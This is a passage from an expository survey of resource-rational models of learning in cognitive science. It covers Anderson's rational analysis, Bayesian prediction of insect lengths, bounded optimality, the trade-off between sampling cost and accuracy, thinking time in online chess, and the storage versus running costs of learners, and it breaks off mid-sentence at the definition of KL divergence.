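# Resource-rational models of learning: limited computation in rational analysis and the use of meta-learning to set a learner's complexity

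## Rational analysis and the cost of exact inference

Resource-rational models in cognitive science explain how people learn by working out the best learning procedure for a mind that can do only a limited amount of computation. They developed from rational analysis, in which a researcher derives the best possible solution to a task and then checks whether people behave accordingly. Rational analysis mostly ignores how much computation the solution requires. This is a serious omission for learning, because the best solution is usually Bayesian inference, which uses probability theory to revise beliefs in light of data, and exact Bayesian inference is infeasible except in small or specially convenient problems. Some modellers now account for limited computation by using meta-learning, which trains artificial neural networks on many related tasks until they become learning algorithms, and by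 limiting the size or complexity of those networks.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of learning from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which an algorithm learns if its performance on a task, by a given measure, improves with experience. The definition covers a person, a formula and a network because it doesn't depend on how the learner works internally. In the paper's running example, a biologist has just discovered an insect species and wants to predict the length of the next specimen. The biologist has measured three so far, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Those measurements are the experience, and the average squared error of the predictions could serve as the measure of performance. The biologist has learned something if the predictions are better after the three measurements than before.

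### Anderson's procedure

The psychologist John R. Anderson introduced the term "rational analysis" in 1990. An encyclopedia entry by Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, sets the method out in six steps:

1. State precisely what the cognitive system's goals are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits.
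4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Compare that behaviour with the experimental literature.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and go round again.

Human memory was one of Anderson's first applications, and Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, work through it step by step. The goal is to keep each memory about as available as it is likely to be useful. In the environment, that likelihood falls with time. A reader who saw a fact about Iraq one sentence ago will probably need it in the next sentence, while one who saw it several days ago probably will not. Anderson's only assumption about computational limits was that memory searches items one after another at a fixed cost C per item. If p is the probability that an item is needed and G is the gain from retrieving it, the search should stop when pG falls below C. If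 p declines with time along a power curve, steeply at first and then more slowly, recall should follow the same kind of curve. On this account, forgetting is a good strategy, whereas most memory researchers had treated it as a side effect of faulty storage or retrieval.

Critics, including Herbert Simon, called such explanations "just-so stories" in which the theorist makes up an environment that happens to yield the data. Anderson concedes that most models of this kind lack hard evidence that they describe the environments people live in. There is some evidence for memory. Anderson and Lael Schooler treated each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand on the reader's memory and found that words recurred with roughly the statistics the model had assumed. Those early databases were too small for quantitative predictions. Later work with Twitter messages and Reddit comments required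 changes to the model and then produced precise predictions. This answers the criticism reasonably well for memory, but other domains would need the same kind of counting.

Step four raises another problem because, as Chater and Oaksford point out, good behaviour need not resemble the best behaviour. Researchers tacitly assume that it does when they compare people with an optimum. In the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of towns, for example, many routes are nearly as short as the shortest one but look quite different from it and from each other. A person could therefore do almost as well as possible while matching the derived optimum badly.

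### Bayesian inference on three insects

The optimal learning algorithm depends on the environment, because no algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems. For the insect example, Binz and colleagues therefore make some assumptions that they admit are somewhat unrealistic. Lengths within a species follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, μ, and a standard deviation of 2 cm, which the biologist knows. Across species, the means follow a normal distribution centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm.

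The distribution of means across species is the *prior*, p(μ): what the biologist believes about this species before measuring any specimen. The *likelihood*, p(data | μ), is the probability of the measured lengths for any given value of the mean. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, which is what the biologist should believe about μ afterwards:

p(μ | data) = p(data | μ) p(μ) / ∫ p(data | μ) p(μ) dμ

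With normal distributions the calculation reduces to a weighted average. Each source of information gets a weight equal to one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The prior gets 1/9, or about 0.11. Each measurement gets 1/4, so the three together get 0.75. The measurements average 14.33 cm, and the posterior mean is

(0.11 × 10 + 0.75 × 14.33) / (0.11 + 0.75) ≈ 13.8 cm.

The weights add up to 0.86, so the posterior standard deviation is one over the square root of 0.86, or about 1.1 cm. The data receive roughly 87% of the total weight, and the prior moves the estimate about half a centimetre toward the typical insect.

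The biologist, however, wanted to predict the next specimen, which requires the *posterior predictive distribution*, the probabilities a Bayesian learner assigns to the next observation given the data so far. This distribution is the average of the predictions under every possible value of μ, weighted by each value's posterior probability. Its variance is the sum of the posterior variance of μ, 1.16, and the variance among individual insects, 4. The total is 5.16, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. More measurements would shrink the posterior variance of μ toward zero but would not change the variance among insects.

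| Lengths seen (cm) | Mean of posterior | Standard deviation of posterior | Standard deviation of prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 14.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 16, 12 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 16, 12, 15 | 13.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Binz and colleagues justify this benchmark with a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975. Suppose a forecaster states a probability distribution for the next length and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the length observed. Averaged over all the species the biologist might have met, no forecast scores higher than the posterior predictive distribution. Cognitive scientists use the term "ideal observer" for a model that always makes this best possible inference, with no limit on computation.

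The same holds for squared error. Before any data, the expected squared error of the best prediction is 13. After measuring three insects it is 5.16, so the Bayesian learner has learned in Mitchell's sense. A cruder learner that ignores the prior and predicts the plain average of the measurements has an expected error of 5.33 after three insects, only 3% worse. After one insect, its expected error is 8 against the Bayesian learner's 6.8, about 18% worse. How much accuracy a shortcut loses therefore depends on the situation in which the learner uses it.

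### Why exact inference soon becomes infeasible

Exact Bayesian inference is difficult because of the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which adds up prior times likelihood over every possible value of the unknowns so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. If only μ is unknown, a computer could try 100 candidate values and add just 100 terms. If the standard deviation within the species were also unknown, the computer would need every pair of values, which makes 10,000 terms. Ten unknowns with 100 candidate values each need 10²⁰ terms, which would take about 3,000 years to add at a billion per second. Binz and colleagues are referring to this exponential growth when they call Bayesian inference intractable. Some problems have a structure that breaks the sum into manageable pieces, but a modeller cannot count on it.

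The insect example did not require the sum because a normal prior and a normal likelihood give a normal posterior, for which there is a formula. Only certain pairings of prior and likelihood have this property, and making a model slightly more realistic can remove it. Suppose males and females have different mean lengths, both unknown, and the biologist did not record the sex of each specimen. The exact posterior must then account for every way of dividing the specimens between the sexes. There are eight ways to divide three insects and more than a billion ways to divide thirty.

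Simon similarly argued that a chess player choosing a move by exact calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, a comparison repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. The statistician Leonard Savage worried about a case where exact computation is possible but foolish. Strictly applied, probability theory requires a person who must bet on some remote digit of π to calculate that digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove, that any such theory would run into paradox.

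A learner does not have to evaluate the sum at all, though. It only has to turn the lengths seen so far into a prediction, and a *recurrent neural network* is a device that can do this. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. A recurrent network, as the textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs* describes it, takes in a sequence one item at a time. At each step it combines the new item x with the values h that its *hidden units* held after the previous step:

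new h = g(U × old h + W × x), prediction = f(V × new h)

Here g and f are the fixed curves, and the tables of numbers U, W and V are the network's *weights*. The weights stay the same from one insect to the next, while the hidden units change with every measurement and store what the network has retained from the sequence so far. Two numbers would be enough for the biologist's problem, the count of specimens and their total length, because the posterior depends on nothing else in the data. The weights, which a modeller sets by training, determine whether the network comes to store anything as useful as these two numbers.

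### Human departures from Bayes, and Simon's scissors

Exact inference is hard, but people do not necessarily do it badly. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) review evidence that people come close to the optimum in perception and motor control under natural conditions. In judgment and decision-making, however, psychologists starting in the late 1960s documented dozens of systematic deviations from logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice, a few of which bear directly on learning.

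People sometimes neglect base rates, which means they give too little weight to prior information. A biologist who did this would see a first specimen of 16 cm and predict 16 cm for the next, even though typical insects are much shorter. Conservatism is the opposite error, in which people revise their beliefs too little in response to evidence. After seeing all three specimens, a conservative biologist might raise the prediction from 10 to about 11.9 cm, only half the change that Bayes' theorem requires. People make both errors, so a modeller cannot fix the Bayesian account by assuming that everyone gives the data slightly too much weight, or slightly too little. People also rely on heuristics, which are simple rules that use a small part of the available information and skip most of the calculation.

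When behaviour and optimum disagree like this, researchers have traditionally done one of three things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some change the problem, by supposing that people have a different goal or have adapted to a different environment from the one in the laboratory. This is step six of Anderson's procedure, and Lieder and Griffiths count the gambler's fallacy and the confirmation bias among the errors that researchers have explained in this way. But a theorist who can choose the environment freely can make many errors look optimal, which again risks a just-so story. Others turn to psychological mechanisms and describe the heuristics people use. Psychologists have proposed so many heuristics, however, that Lieder and Griffiths complain it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. The third approach, resource-rational analysis,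 still derives an optimum but builds the limits of computation into it.

The idea that limits belong in the definition of rationality goes back to Simon, who in the 1950s proposed *bounded rationality* to replace the all-knowing, all-calculating agent of economic theory. He wanted a standard that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have in the environments where they live. One suggestion was *satisficing*, which means looking through the options until one is good enough and taking it. Much later, in *Invariants of Human Behavior*, Simon (1990) compared rational behaviour to what a pair of scissors cuts, with blades that are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor" (quoted by Chater and Oaksford). Researchers in this field still use the image. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way* argues that, just as nobody can explain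 how scissors cut by looking at one blade, psychologists who study only cognitive limitations will hardly understand why thinking works as well as it does.

It is less clear how much attention rational analysis has paid to computational limits. Chater and Oaksford hold that its practitioners care about these limits as much as about the environment, and the search cost C in the memory model gives that claim some support. But C is one number in a model whose predictions come mostly from the environment, and Anderson says the early analyses deliberately kept computational assumptions to a minimum. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that the method as it stands cannot account for errors that arise from limited resources. They are just as critical of the way many psychologists have used "bounded rationality" without saying what the bound is or how it constrains performance, since infinitely many mechanisms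 are compatible with an unspecified limit.

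## Resource-rational analysis: the best use of limited computation

Lieder and Griffiths deal with the problem of unspecified limits by putting the limits into the quantity that a good mechanism maximises. They call a mental procedure, or heuristic, resource-rational for a given brain and environment if no other procedure that the brain can run has a higher expected payoff after subtracting the cost of running it. In the notation of Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation on the subject, the best heuristic is

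h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }

H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain B can execute, and u(result) is how much the person values the resulting judgment or decision. The cost depends on the heuristic's running time t, the mental resources ρ it uses during that time, such as working memory, and λ, the value that each unit of those resources would have produced per unit of time if used elsewhere. E[ ] is an average over the situations the person could be in, given what the person has observed and already believes.

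The definition applies to the biologist who predicts insect lengths. Suppose the biologist can run only two procedures, the Bayesian weighted average and the plain average of the measurements, and that using the prior takes extra effort equivalent to 0.5 units of squared error. After one insect, the expected error is 6.8 with the prior and 8.0 without it, so the reduction of 1.2 justifies the effort. After two insects, the expected errors are 5.6 and 6.0, and the reduction of 0.4 does not. A resource-rational biologist would therefore use the prior after the first insect and the plain average from the second onward. A psychologist who compared this biologist with an ideal observer would report base-rate neglect, but only from the second insect onward.

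### The five steps

The procedure of Lieder and Griffiths keeps the outline of Anderson's and replaces the minimal assumptions about computation with explicit ones:

1. Describe the aspect of cognition as a problem, together with its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate that solution, what each costs to run, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm in the class with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
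4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. If they disagree in important ways, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Lieder's work on anchoring follows these steps. Anchoring is the tendency for a numerical estimate to stay close to a number the person already had in mind. The problem is to estimate a quantity, and the ideal solution is the Bayesian one. The proposed algorithm starts at the anchor and makes small random adjustments, each of which takes time. In Lieder's illustration, the anchor no longer influences the estimate after 250 adjustments. But the number of adjustments that minimises the combined penalty for error and time is far smaller, so the best estimate for someone in a hurry remains biased toward the anchor. The model predicts more bias when the penalty for time is high and less when the penalty for error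 is high, and two experiments confirmed both predictions.

Step five lets an analyst stop while people still fall well short of the model, provided the analyst has made a reasonable attempt to get the constraints right. The analyst can then conclude that people waste some of their resources. Lieder and colleagues compared people's choices among gambles with the best heuristics for the task and found that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

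### From Simon to bounded optimality

In 1976 Simon wrote of finding the best decision "net of computational costs". A few years earlier, the statistician I. J. Good had introduced the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian pointed out a difficulty with both proposals. Good and Simon seemed to be thinking of one decision at a time, so that a chess player would pursue whichever line of thought turns out best for the current move. But choosing that line of thought is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

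Their solution was to optimise the program instead of the individual decision. Let L_M be the set of all programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected score of program l on that machine across a set of environments E. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program in L_M has a higher V. In chess, a program that searched the game to its end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is, but the machine can run it.

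Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for simpler tasks, such as a machine that reads addresses on letters and must drop each letter in a bin before the next one arrives. They also prove that if each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. This is a simple version of Lieder and Griffiths's formula, which came from the same framework.

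The idea spread through cognitive science in the 2010s. In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Icard took up the criticism that it is unclear how Bayesian models of the mind relate to rationality. In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Icard proposes starting from a notion of rationality suited to agents with limited computation, and then asking when such an agent would be Bayesian. The answer depends on the resources that computation uses, which Icard models on thermodynamics. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum argued in *Computational rationality* (2015) that artificial intelligence, cognitive science and neuroscience were converging on a similar view. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths cover the approach at book length in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026).

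These researchers do not entirely agree on what the theory is for. Icard's *Resource Rationality* uses it both as a standard for assessing how well people think and as a source of hypotheses about how they think. Lieder's dissertation also offers it as a standard. The later article by Lieder and Griffiths more cautiously describes it as a method for turning assumptions about limits into models. The cautious version is enough for most modelling, since a hypothesis about how people think can be useful even if nobody ought to think that way.

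### Satisficing, ecological rationality and metareasoning

Resource rationality is a criterion for comparing ways of choosing, and satisficing is sometimes the best of them. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best heuristic in a task where people choose among several bets and uncovering each payoff costs the equivalent of one cent. In one version, some outcomes were much more likely than others and the highest payoff was 25 cents. The search produced a rule that nobody had described before. The rule checks what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. People often used this rule in the environments where it was best. A theorist who merely assumed satisficing would have needed another source for the 16-cent threshold, such as the data.

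Ecological rationality, the programme of Gerd Gigerenzer and others, also stresses simple heuristics and their fit to the environment, but its proponents reject optimisation as a starting point. They first try to find out which heuristics people use, then study where those heuristics work well. A resource-rational analyst instead derives a heuristic first and then looks for it in people. Both approaches can lead researchers to recommend the same rule.

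*Rational metareasoning* is closer to resource-rational analysis. It treats each step of thinking as an action that uses resources, which the agent should take only if the benefit justifies them. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. Gershman and colleagues describe a program that worked this way to advise on emergencies in which a patient had trouble breathing. As it computed, it narrowed the bounds on the probability of a critical condition and kept estimating what further narrowing would be worth, given the danger of delay. When that estimate reached zero, it stopped and recommended a treatment.

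An agent can do metareasoning as it goes along, like this program, or follow a policy worked out in advance. If the policy is good enough, metareasoning is nearly the same as bounded optimality, because the policy is then part of the program. Oh and Gobet distinguish metareasoning, which concerns the use of time and effort within a task, from meta-learning, which concerns what a learner can carry over from one task to another.

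### How many samples are worth drawing?

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose someone has to choose between options A and B, and everything this person knows implies that A is better with probability 0.7. An ideal observer would always choose A and be right 70% of the time. This person cannot work out the 0.7, but can imagine possible states of the world in proportion to their probability. Each imagined state is a *sample*, and it favours A with probability 0.7. The person draws k samples and chooses the option that most of them favour.

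With three samples, the majority favours A if all three do or if exactly two do, which has probability

q = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The choice is correct if the majority favours A and A is better, or if the majority favours B and B is better. The probability of being correct is therefore 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or about 0.61. The last two columns of the table subtract a penalty for each sample, in units where a correct choice is worth 1.

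| Samples | Majority favours A | Choice is correct | Net value at 0.01 per sample | Net value at 0.02 per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (guess) | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.570 | **0.560** |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 | **0.585** | 0.535 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.510 |
| no limit | 1.000 | 0.700 | – | – |

Even numbers of samples are left out because the last sample would add no accuracy. If the person breaks ties by tossing a coin, two samples are exactly as accurate as one, and four are as accurate as three.

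The best policy is to draw one sample at a cost of 0.02 and five at a cost of 0.01. Someone who followed the first policy would choose B 30% of the time. An observer might take this for carelessness, although more thought would cost this person more than it gained. At 0.01, three samples are worth almost as much as five, so finding that people drew three would not be a good reason to reject the theory. The best number depends heavily on the cost, so a modeller who can set the cost freely can justify almost any odd number of samples.

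The formula for accuracy comes from *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014). Many experiments suggest that people respond as if they had drawn only one or a few samples, whereas statisticians who use sampling often draw hundreds or thousands. Vul and colleagues asked how many samples would be best if the only drawback of sampling were the time it takes, which a person could otherwise spend on further decisions. Suppose that acting takes one second, drawing a sample takes another, and each correct choice earns a dollar. In 100 seconds, a person who guesses makes 100 choices and earns about $50. A person who draws one sample per choice has time for only 50 choices, and so would earn at most $50 even with perfect accuracy.

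Sampling usually takes less time than this relative to acting, and errors usually carry a penalty. If a correct choice gains a point and an error loses one, Vul and colleagues find that a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They assume that all values of the underlying probability are equally likely, in which case a guess is right 50% of the time, one sample gives 67%, three give 70%, and no number of samples gives more than 75%, so the first sample brings most of the benefit. Extra samples help most when the probability is around 0.7, so the case in the table relatively favours thinking longer. Vul and colleagues also tried policies that stop as soon as the samples clearly favour one option, and the best number hardly changed.

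These results depend on the person always having another decision to make. Someone who faces a single important choice and has plenty of time should draw many more samples. Vul and colleagues also assume that a person can draw samples from the correct distribution, which may take most of the computation in a complicated problem.

### Thinking time in online chess

Most tests of these ideas use simple laboratory tasks in which the researcher assumes a penalty for thinking. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested the ideas on 12.49 million games (about 519 million moves) played on the website Lichess in 2019. Each player has a clock and loses if it runs out, so time spent on one move leaves less for the rest.

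The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking. They compared the move it chooses after searching one step ahead with the move it chooses after searching 15 steps ahead, a depth at which it plays above grandmaster level. The benefit of computation is the difference between the two moves' probabilities of winning, as estimated by the deeper search. It is zero when both searches choose the same move. In one position, the benefit is large because the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen, which allows a forced checkmate, while the deeper search offers a trade of queens.

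In all 11 time formats, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In games with 60 seconds per player, they thought about 0.67 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was 0. In 600-second games, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Both differences are about 1.1% of the starting time. The relationship was stronger among better players, although the researchers call this difference modest.

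Players can't know the actual benefit of thinking until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also computed an *expected* benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the obvious move was the best one, so that thinking gained nothing, players took longer if the expected benefit was high. Metareasoning predicts this for someone who can't foresee what thinking will gain. However, the calculation takes the size of the uncertainty from the deep search, and a player would have to estimate it some other way.

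The researchers also measured the cost of time by grouping moves by the time left on the clock and the strength of the position, then counting how often players went on to win. The cost rose more than proportionally with the time spent, and it was greater when less time remained. Given such a cost, a player should think longer as the benefit of thinking grows, but by smaller and smaller increases, and should think longer in longer games. The players did both. The cost was not fitted to the thinking times, which removes the usual worry that it was chosen to suit the result.

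The fit is worse in the details. Under the policy implied by the measured costs, players would move steadily faster as their time ran out, but people were slowest in the middle of their time and faster at both ends. They also played at different speeds in different formats, even when the remaining time and the position were comparable. Russek and colleagues suggest that players prepare their openings in advance and learn a typical pace for each format. The diminishing rate may also have another explanation, since response times in many tasks grow with the logarithm of the number of options. The study is good evidence that people adjust their thinking to its benefits and costs in a setting they care about, but it does not show how close they come to the best adjustment or how they make it.

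### The regress of deciding how to think

If thinking takes effort, so does working out how much to think. An agent could calculate whether working that out is worthwhile, but this third calculation would also take effort, and so on without end. Savage similarly suspected a paradox in any theory that counts the effort of thinking. Gigerenzer and colleagues raise a related objection, that optimisation gets mathematically harder with every constraint a theorist adds. If so, a mind too limited to solve the original problem could not solve the constrained one either.

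The usual reply is that people don't have to work out the best use of their computation themselves. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer just runs its program, and the search for a good program happens beforehand. Lieder and Griffiths hold that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good mechanisms for most of the decisions people face. For example, a person who takes the first acceptable bet doesn't calculate that this is the best use of effort.

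Learning has the most direct evidence of any part of this reply. Lieder's model of how people choose among strategies learns from experience to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, using a weighted sum of a few features of the problem. It then picks the strategy with the highest predicted reward minus a penalty for the time. This takes very little computation, so the regress stops after one step, though the model makes some mistakes. In a series of experiments, people who at first thought too little or too much learned to adjust in the right direction. Learning is a good answer to the regress where people get plenty of practice and feedback, but it helps less to explain where the strategies come from.

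### Whether evolution could find the best mechanism

Sanmay Das argued in 2006 that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent is usually impossible because the design problem is intractable. Das added that it is unclear which problems the designer should expect the agent to meet. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) extended the point about intractable design to evolution and gave a proof.

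They define an adaptation problem with a set of situations, a set of possible actions, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible cognitive architectures, each of which uses some amount of resources. The task is to find an architecture whose actions score at least some minimum on average and whose resource use stays below some maximum. They then show how to translate a known hard problem, Exact Cover by 3-Sets, into this one. In Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the task is to decide whether some of the groups in a collection of three-item groups together contain every item exactly once. Because the translation is quick, a fast general method for finding resource-rational architectures would also give a fast method for exact cover. Computer scientists almost universally believe that no such method exists.

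The proof applies even if evolution only needs to find something good enough, because it allows for a minimum score well below the best. Rich and colleagues argue that it also applies if evolution works by random variation and has no goal, because random search is subject to the same limits on computation, as is cultural evolution. They prove the same result for ecological rationality's toolbox of heuristics and for theories that divide the whole mind into specialised modules, so it doesn't favour these rivals of resource rationality. The only architecture in their comparison that is tractable to evolve is the classical one, which tries every action and takes the best. Its program is short and stays the same in every environment, but running it takes far too much computation.

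The proof concerns the worst case, however. It rules out a method that succeeds quickly for every possible set of situations, but evolution only had to find methods for the situations our ancestors met, which may have been much easier than the hardest possible ones. Rich and colleagues allow for this and suggest that the world must be somehow "friendly" to minds and perhaps to evolution, though they add that this is not yet an explanation. They have shown that "evolution found it" cannot be the whole answer to the regress. Anyone who gives that answer also needs to explain what made the search easy. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect the search to have been perfect, since the processes that adapt people's heuristics have limits too.

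A modeller has a similar problem at step three of the analysis. In the sampling example, the modeller can try each value of k, but there are far too many possible learning algorithms to try them all. A computer can search for a good one, as Lieder and colleagues did for gambles, and the modeller then compares people with the best mechanism the search happened to find.

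## The cost of storing a learner and the cost of running it

The costs in Lieder and Griffiths's formula arise while a heuristic is running. A mind also has to store the heuristic between uses, and one that runs quickly may need a lot of storage. Binz and colleagues separate the two costs with a distinction from the information theorist Thomas Cover. A learner's *algorithmic complexity* is the number of bits needed to store it, and its *computational complexity* is the time, memory or effort needed to run it. Both involve memory. The biologist's rule for weighing measurements against the prior has to be stored before the biologist finds the first insect, whereas the count and total of the lengths take up memory only while the biologist is using the rule.

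### Why nobody can compute the shortest program

Programs of different lengths can implement the same learner, so counting a learner's bits requires a convention. The natural one is to count the bits in the shortest program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a file is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed general-purpose computer. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes it as the length of the file's "ultimately compressed version". *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) extends the definition to functions, using the length of the shortest program that computes the function. This covers learners, since a learner is a function from past observations to a prediction. Switching to a different computer changes the complexity by no more than a constant, but for two short programs that constant could easily exceed the difference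 between them.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could go through the whole numbers in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. Such a number must exist, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. But the program that prints it is little more than 10,000 bits long, so the number's complexity must also be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a general version of this proof and traces it to Berry's paradox about the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than some fixed number of words.

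The underlying difficulty, as *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) explains, is that nobody can work out the output of every program. To prove that a 500-bit program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program, including some that keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. An upper limit is easy to find, since any program that works provides one. Vitányi is critical of the most popular way of approximating the true value, which he associates with papers that don't care about "theoretical niceties", and he considers the sounder proposals hard to apply. Binz and colleagues give this problem as one reason most resource-rational models limit only the cost of running a learner, but they acknowledge that several researchers have used approximations to study people and animals.

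### A table, a search and a network

A modeller who gives up on finding the shortest program for a learner can still count the bits in the program at hand. By this measure, learners that take fewer bits to store often take more computation to run.

Suppose the biologist rounds every length to a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 32, which takes five bits to record. A lookup table with the best prediction for every possible sequence of three insects has 32³ = 32,768 entries and takes up about 164,000 bits. For sequences of ten insects, the table has about 10¹⁵ entries and needs some 700 terabytes. Making a prediction takes a single lookup in either case. (The Kolmogorov complexity of both tables is small, because a short program could generate them from the weighted-average formula. This measure ignores how long a program runs, so it gives full credit for compressing the table and charges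 nothing for unpacking it. For a mind that keeps the table and has never known the formula, the longer figure is the relevant one.)

Exhaustive search has the opposite profile, with a short program that can take a long time to run. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the procedure in a few lines of code, which take the first option as the best so far, evaluate each of the others in turn, and keep whichever is better. Increasing the number of options from ten to a million barely changes the code, but the number of evaluations grows in proportion. The sum in Bayes' theorem is similar, since a few lines are enough to specify the calculation for ten unknowns that would take 3,000 years.

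In a recurrent neural network, the resources needed for storage and for running are harder to separate. Suppose a recurrent layer has five inputs and ten hidden units. Each hidden unit has a weight for every input, a weight for the previous value of every hidden unit, and one constant. That is 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 numbers per unit, or 160 for the layer. With five hidden units, each has 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 numbers, and the layer has 55. At 32 bits per number, storage falls from 5,120 bits to 1,760. The smaller layer also takes less memory and computation to run, because it keeps five values between observations instead of ten and does 50 multiplications at each step instead of 150.

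Binz and colleagues treat reducing the number of hidden units as a limit on computational complexity, since it reduces the memory needed to run the network. But it also removes about two thirds of the stored weights. If a network with fewer hidden units behaves more like people, we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the limit on storage or the limit on computation was responsible. A modeller who wants to limit only storage can keep all ten units and store their weights less precisely, which saves bits but still requires the 150 multiplications. The easiest way to limit only computation is to use a procedure that repeats the same step and can stop early.

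### Learners that keep only a few samples

Sampling is a procedure of this kind. Its program is the same for one sample as for a thousand, except for the number at which it stops, so when Vul and colleagues calculate how many samples to draw, they consider only the computation needed to run the learner. A learner also has to revise its samples as data arrive. A *particle filter* does this by holding a number of complete guesses about the world, called particles. After each observation, it updates the guesses, tends to drop those that made the observation unlikely, and copies those that made it likely. With enough particles, the collection comes arbitrarily close to the exact Bayesian posterior.

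Daw and Courville, in *The pigeon as particle filter*, used a single particle, the smallest possible number, to explain a puzzle about conditioning. When researchers average over many pigeons, pecking at a signal for food rises slowly and smoothly to a plateau, much as a Bayesian estimate would. But Gallistel and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that an individual bird often begins to respond within a single trial, and its rate of pecking keeps changing abruptly afterwards.

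Each simulated bird in the model holds one estimate of how much food the signal predicts and treats it as certain. After every trial, it draws a new estimate from the posterior it would have if the old one had been correct. The bird also allows that the world may have suddenly changed, and the more an outcome surprises it, the more likely it is to discard its estimate and draw a new one. Most of the simulated birds started responding abruptly, and the variation across birds in how long this took closely matched the real data. The average over birds was still smooth.

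The same model can explain *backward blocking*, a result that seems to require much more elaborate beliefs. Two signals, A and B, appear together with a reward, and then B appears with the reward alone. People afterwards expect less from A, as if they had remembered that either signal might be responsible. A learner with one particle cannot keep both possibilities in mind. But learners who happened to credit A are surprised when B alone brings the reward, so they tend to draw new estimates, while those who credited B keep theirs. Average belief in A therefore falls, although no individual weighed the two possibilities. Daw and Courville call the single particle a proof of concept and think it would be "highly maladaptive" never to track uncertainty. They also had to assume sudden changes, since without them a one-particle bird learns smoothly. The pigeon data therefore support the small number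 of particles only in combination with other assumptions.

Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, applied particle filters to Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories. An exact learner has to consider every way of dividing the objects into clusters, and ten objects can be divided in 115,975 ways. Anderson's own method kept a single division and always put the next object in its most probable cluster, which made it extremely sensitive to the order of the objects. A particle filter instead chooses the cluster at random in proportion to its probability. In a small test case, 100 particles gave nearly the exact posterior. A single particle gave one division per run, but the average over 10,000 runs was close to the posterior, with a slight bias because a single particle cannot correct its earlier assignments.

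Sanborn and colleagues conclude that one particle describes people well. However, their correlations with human ratings in one classic experiment reveal little about the number of particles. After as much training as the participants had, the correlation was 0.90 for one particle, 0.93 for a hundred, and 0.95 for Anderson's original method. Effects of presentation order are more informative, because people show them and a filter with very many particles adds no order effects of its own. Icard later used simulations to show that an analysis starting from bounded rationality could reproduce the category-learning results.

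### A price on leaving the prior

A modeller can also limit a learner by charging it for changing its mind. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence, which for a new distribution π and a prior π₀ is

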